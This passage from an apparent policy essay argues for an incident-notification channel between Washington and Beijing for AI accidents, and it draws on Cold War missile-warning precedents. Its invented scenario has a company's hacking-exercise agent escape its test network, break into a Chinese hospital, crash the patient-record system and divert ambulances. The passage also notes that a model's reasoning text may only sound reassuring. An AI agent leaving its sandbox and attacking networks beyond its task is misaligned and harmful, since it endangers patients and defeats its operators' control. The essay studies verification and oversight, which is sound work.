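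The United States and Russia had already tried a temporary version. Many computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that the change from 1999 to 2000 could cause false warnings. For about three weeks around the new year, Russian officers joined Americans at an air force base in Colorado, where they watched American warning data and could call Moscow directly. The date change caused no false warnings. American sensors detected three short-range missiles that Russian forces had fired at Chechnya, but the launches caused no crisis.

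The Moscow centre never opened. The two governments disagreed over whether the United States should pay Russian taxes on the equipment it brought in, and over who would be liable for accidents or damage. Disputes about American missile defences later made cooperation harder. Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised in 2009 to revive the project but did not succeed.

The quarrel over taxes suggests that the secrecy of the data was not the only obstacle, and perhaps not the main one. The Colorado centre avoided the tax problem because it used American equipment on American soil, and it also had a firm deadline. A simpler 1988 agreement, under which Washington and Moscow notify each other at least a day before they test long-range missiles, has lasted far longer. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving notice even as it suspended New START. For AI incidents, messages between existing offices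 are therefore a safer start than a joint centre with shared equipment.

An AI channel would lack one advantage of the missile centre, where each country could check the other's report because both countries' sensors could observe the same launch. With a runaway agent, each side holds evidence that the other needs. The operator's records show what the agent was told and what it tried to do, while the victim's records show what happened to its network.

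### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an agent on hacking exercises and has accidentally left a route to the internet open. The agent reaches the network of a hospital in a Chinese city. All the details are invented, and the times are in UTC.

| Time | Event | Who has a record |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14 | The agent leaves its test network | The company |
| 02:41 | It guesses a password and enters the hospital's appointment server | The company and the hospital |
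| 03:05 | It tries to reach other machines, and the patient-record system crashes | The company and the hospital |
| 03:30 | The hospital turns ambulances away | The hospital |
| 05:50 | Hospital engineers trace the traffic to a server in the United States | The hospital |
| 09:20 | An alarm goes off at the company, and staff stop the test | The company; the hospital sees the traffic end |
| 13:00 | Washington notifies Beijing | Both governments |

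Chinese officials wait just over seven hours for an explanation after learning that someone using an American server has disabled a hospital. The incidents of 2026 suggest that an explanation would usually take longer.

The first notice could be as brief as a missile warning. It would give the time of the incident, the kind of system, the internet addresses it used, when staff stopped it and the name of someone who can answer questions. Chinese engineers could immediately compare the addresses and times with the hospital's log and block any remaining connection. The notice would not need to name the model or describe the flaw it exploited.

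This would help to limit the damage, but would not prove that the intrusion was an accident. For that, Beijing would want more evidence.

| Evidence | How it could point to an accident | Why its holder might withhold it | Why the other state might doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | They describe a practice target and never mention the hospital | They reveal what the company trains its agents to attack | Someone could have written them that morning |
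| The agent's action log | The agent tried several unrelated networks before it found the hospital | It reveals methods that would work elsewhere | The company could have added or removed entries |
| The agent's written reasoning | The agent mistook the hospital for part of the exercise | A competitor could train a model on it | The model may have learned to write reassuring text |
| The record of the shutdown | Staff stopped the test minutes after the alarm | It reveals how long they failed to notice | An attacker also stops when the job is done |
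| Logs from other victims | The same agent probed a dental clinic in Brazil | The company may not want to admit to more breaches | The other probes could be a cover |
| The hospital's log | The agent did not search for particular patients or copy their files | It exposes weak defences and what Chinese monitoring can detect | China could have removed or added entries |

Power readings would not help, since they would look the same in an accident and in an attack.

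The agent's instructions are the most direct evidence of what the company intended, but they are easy to forge afterwards unless the company sent a hash of them to an outside body before the test. Even a matching hash would not rule out a staged accident, because a government could give an agent innocent instructions and deliberately leave the route to the internet open.

Logs from a third country are harder to stage. Chinese officials could ask the Brazilian dental clinic for its records without going through Washington. An intelligence agency interested in the Chinese hospital would also have little reason to probe the clinic, except as cover.

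The two main logs are most useful together. If fifty actions in the company's log match the hospital's log to the second, Beijing can be fairly confident that it has the right log and that nobody has removed the actions against the hospital. But whichever side hands over its log first gives the other a chance to fake a matching one. To prevent this, the two sides could exchange hashes of their logs before either hands over its log.

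Washington may not be able to supply all of this. The logs belong to the company, which might refuse the request or take weeks to search them. Beijing may not believe that the US government lacks the power to obtain them. American officials would also hesitate to hand over transcripts, given their complaints about distillation.

If the hospital were in Ohio and the agent ran on a Chinese model, there might be even less evidence. Several leading Chinese models have public weights, so anyone could have downloaded and run one. Beijing might truthfully reply that it has no records, and American officials would struggle to distinguish that answer from a refusal to share them.

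### Notice or silence

A notice can reveal weaknesses on both sides. The rival learns that a company lost control of an agent and roughly how long its staff took to realize it. A victim that replies in detail reveals what its own monitoring can detect. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful when tensions rise, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

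The argument on the other side is that silence encourages a worse interpretation. A simple calculation with invented figures shows when this is true. Suppose Chinese officials initially put the chance that the intrusion was an accident at 30 per cent. They expect Washington to report 80 per cent of accidents within a day, and to send a false accident notice after 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. Once they receive a notice, the chance of an accident is

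*(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%.*

If a day passes without a notice from Washington, the probability that the intrusion was an accident falls to about 10 per cent, whereas a notice would make an accident more likely than not.

The result depends heavily on how quickly operators detect accidents. If Washington could report only 30 per cent of them within a day, because companies had not noticed the rest, a day of silence would lower the estimate only from 30 to about 27 per cent. Chinese officials would be right to read little into the silence, but they would still suspect an attack. Faster detection inside companies would make the channel more informative, even if the two governments never exchanged logs.

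False notices would weaken it. If attackers claimed an accident as often as honest operators reported one, a notice would leave the estimate at 30 per cent. The supporting evidence matters because a matching log or an earlier hash makes a false claim harder to sustain.

The case for a prompt notice is strong in the hospital example, because China already knows about the intrusion and Washington gives away little by confirming where it came from. The decision is harder if the victim has noticed nothing. A notice would reveal a weakness in China's own network and an embarrassing failure at an American company, and many officials would prefer to keep quiet. But the notice would be unusually convincing, since an attacker has little reason to report an undetected break-in. If attackers did so in only 1 of 100 cases, and Washington still reported 80 per cent of accidents, the same calculation would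 put the chance of an accident at about 97 per cent.
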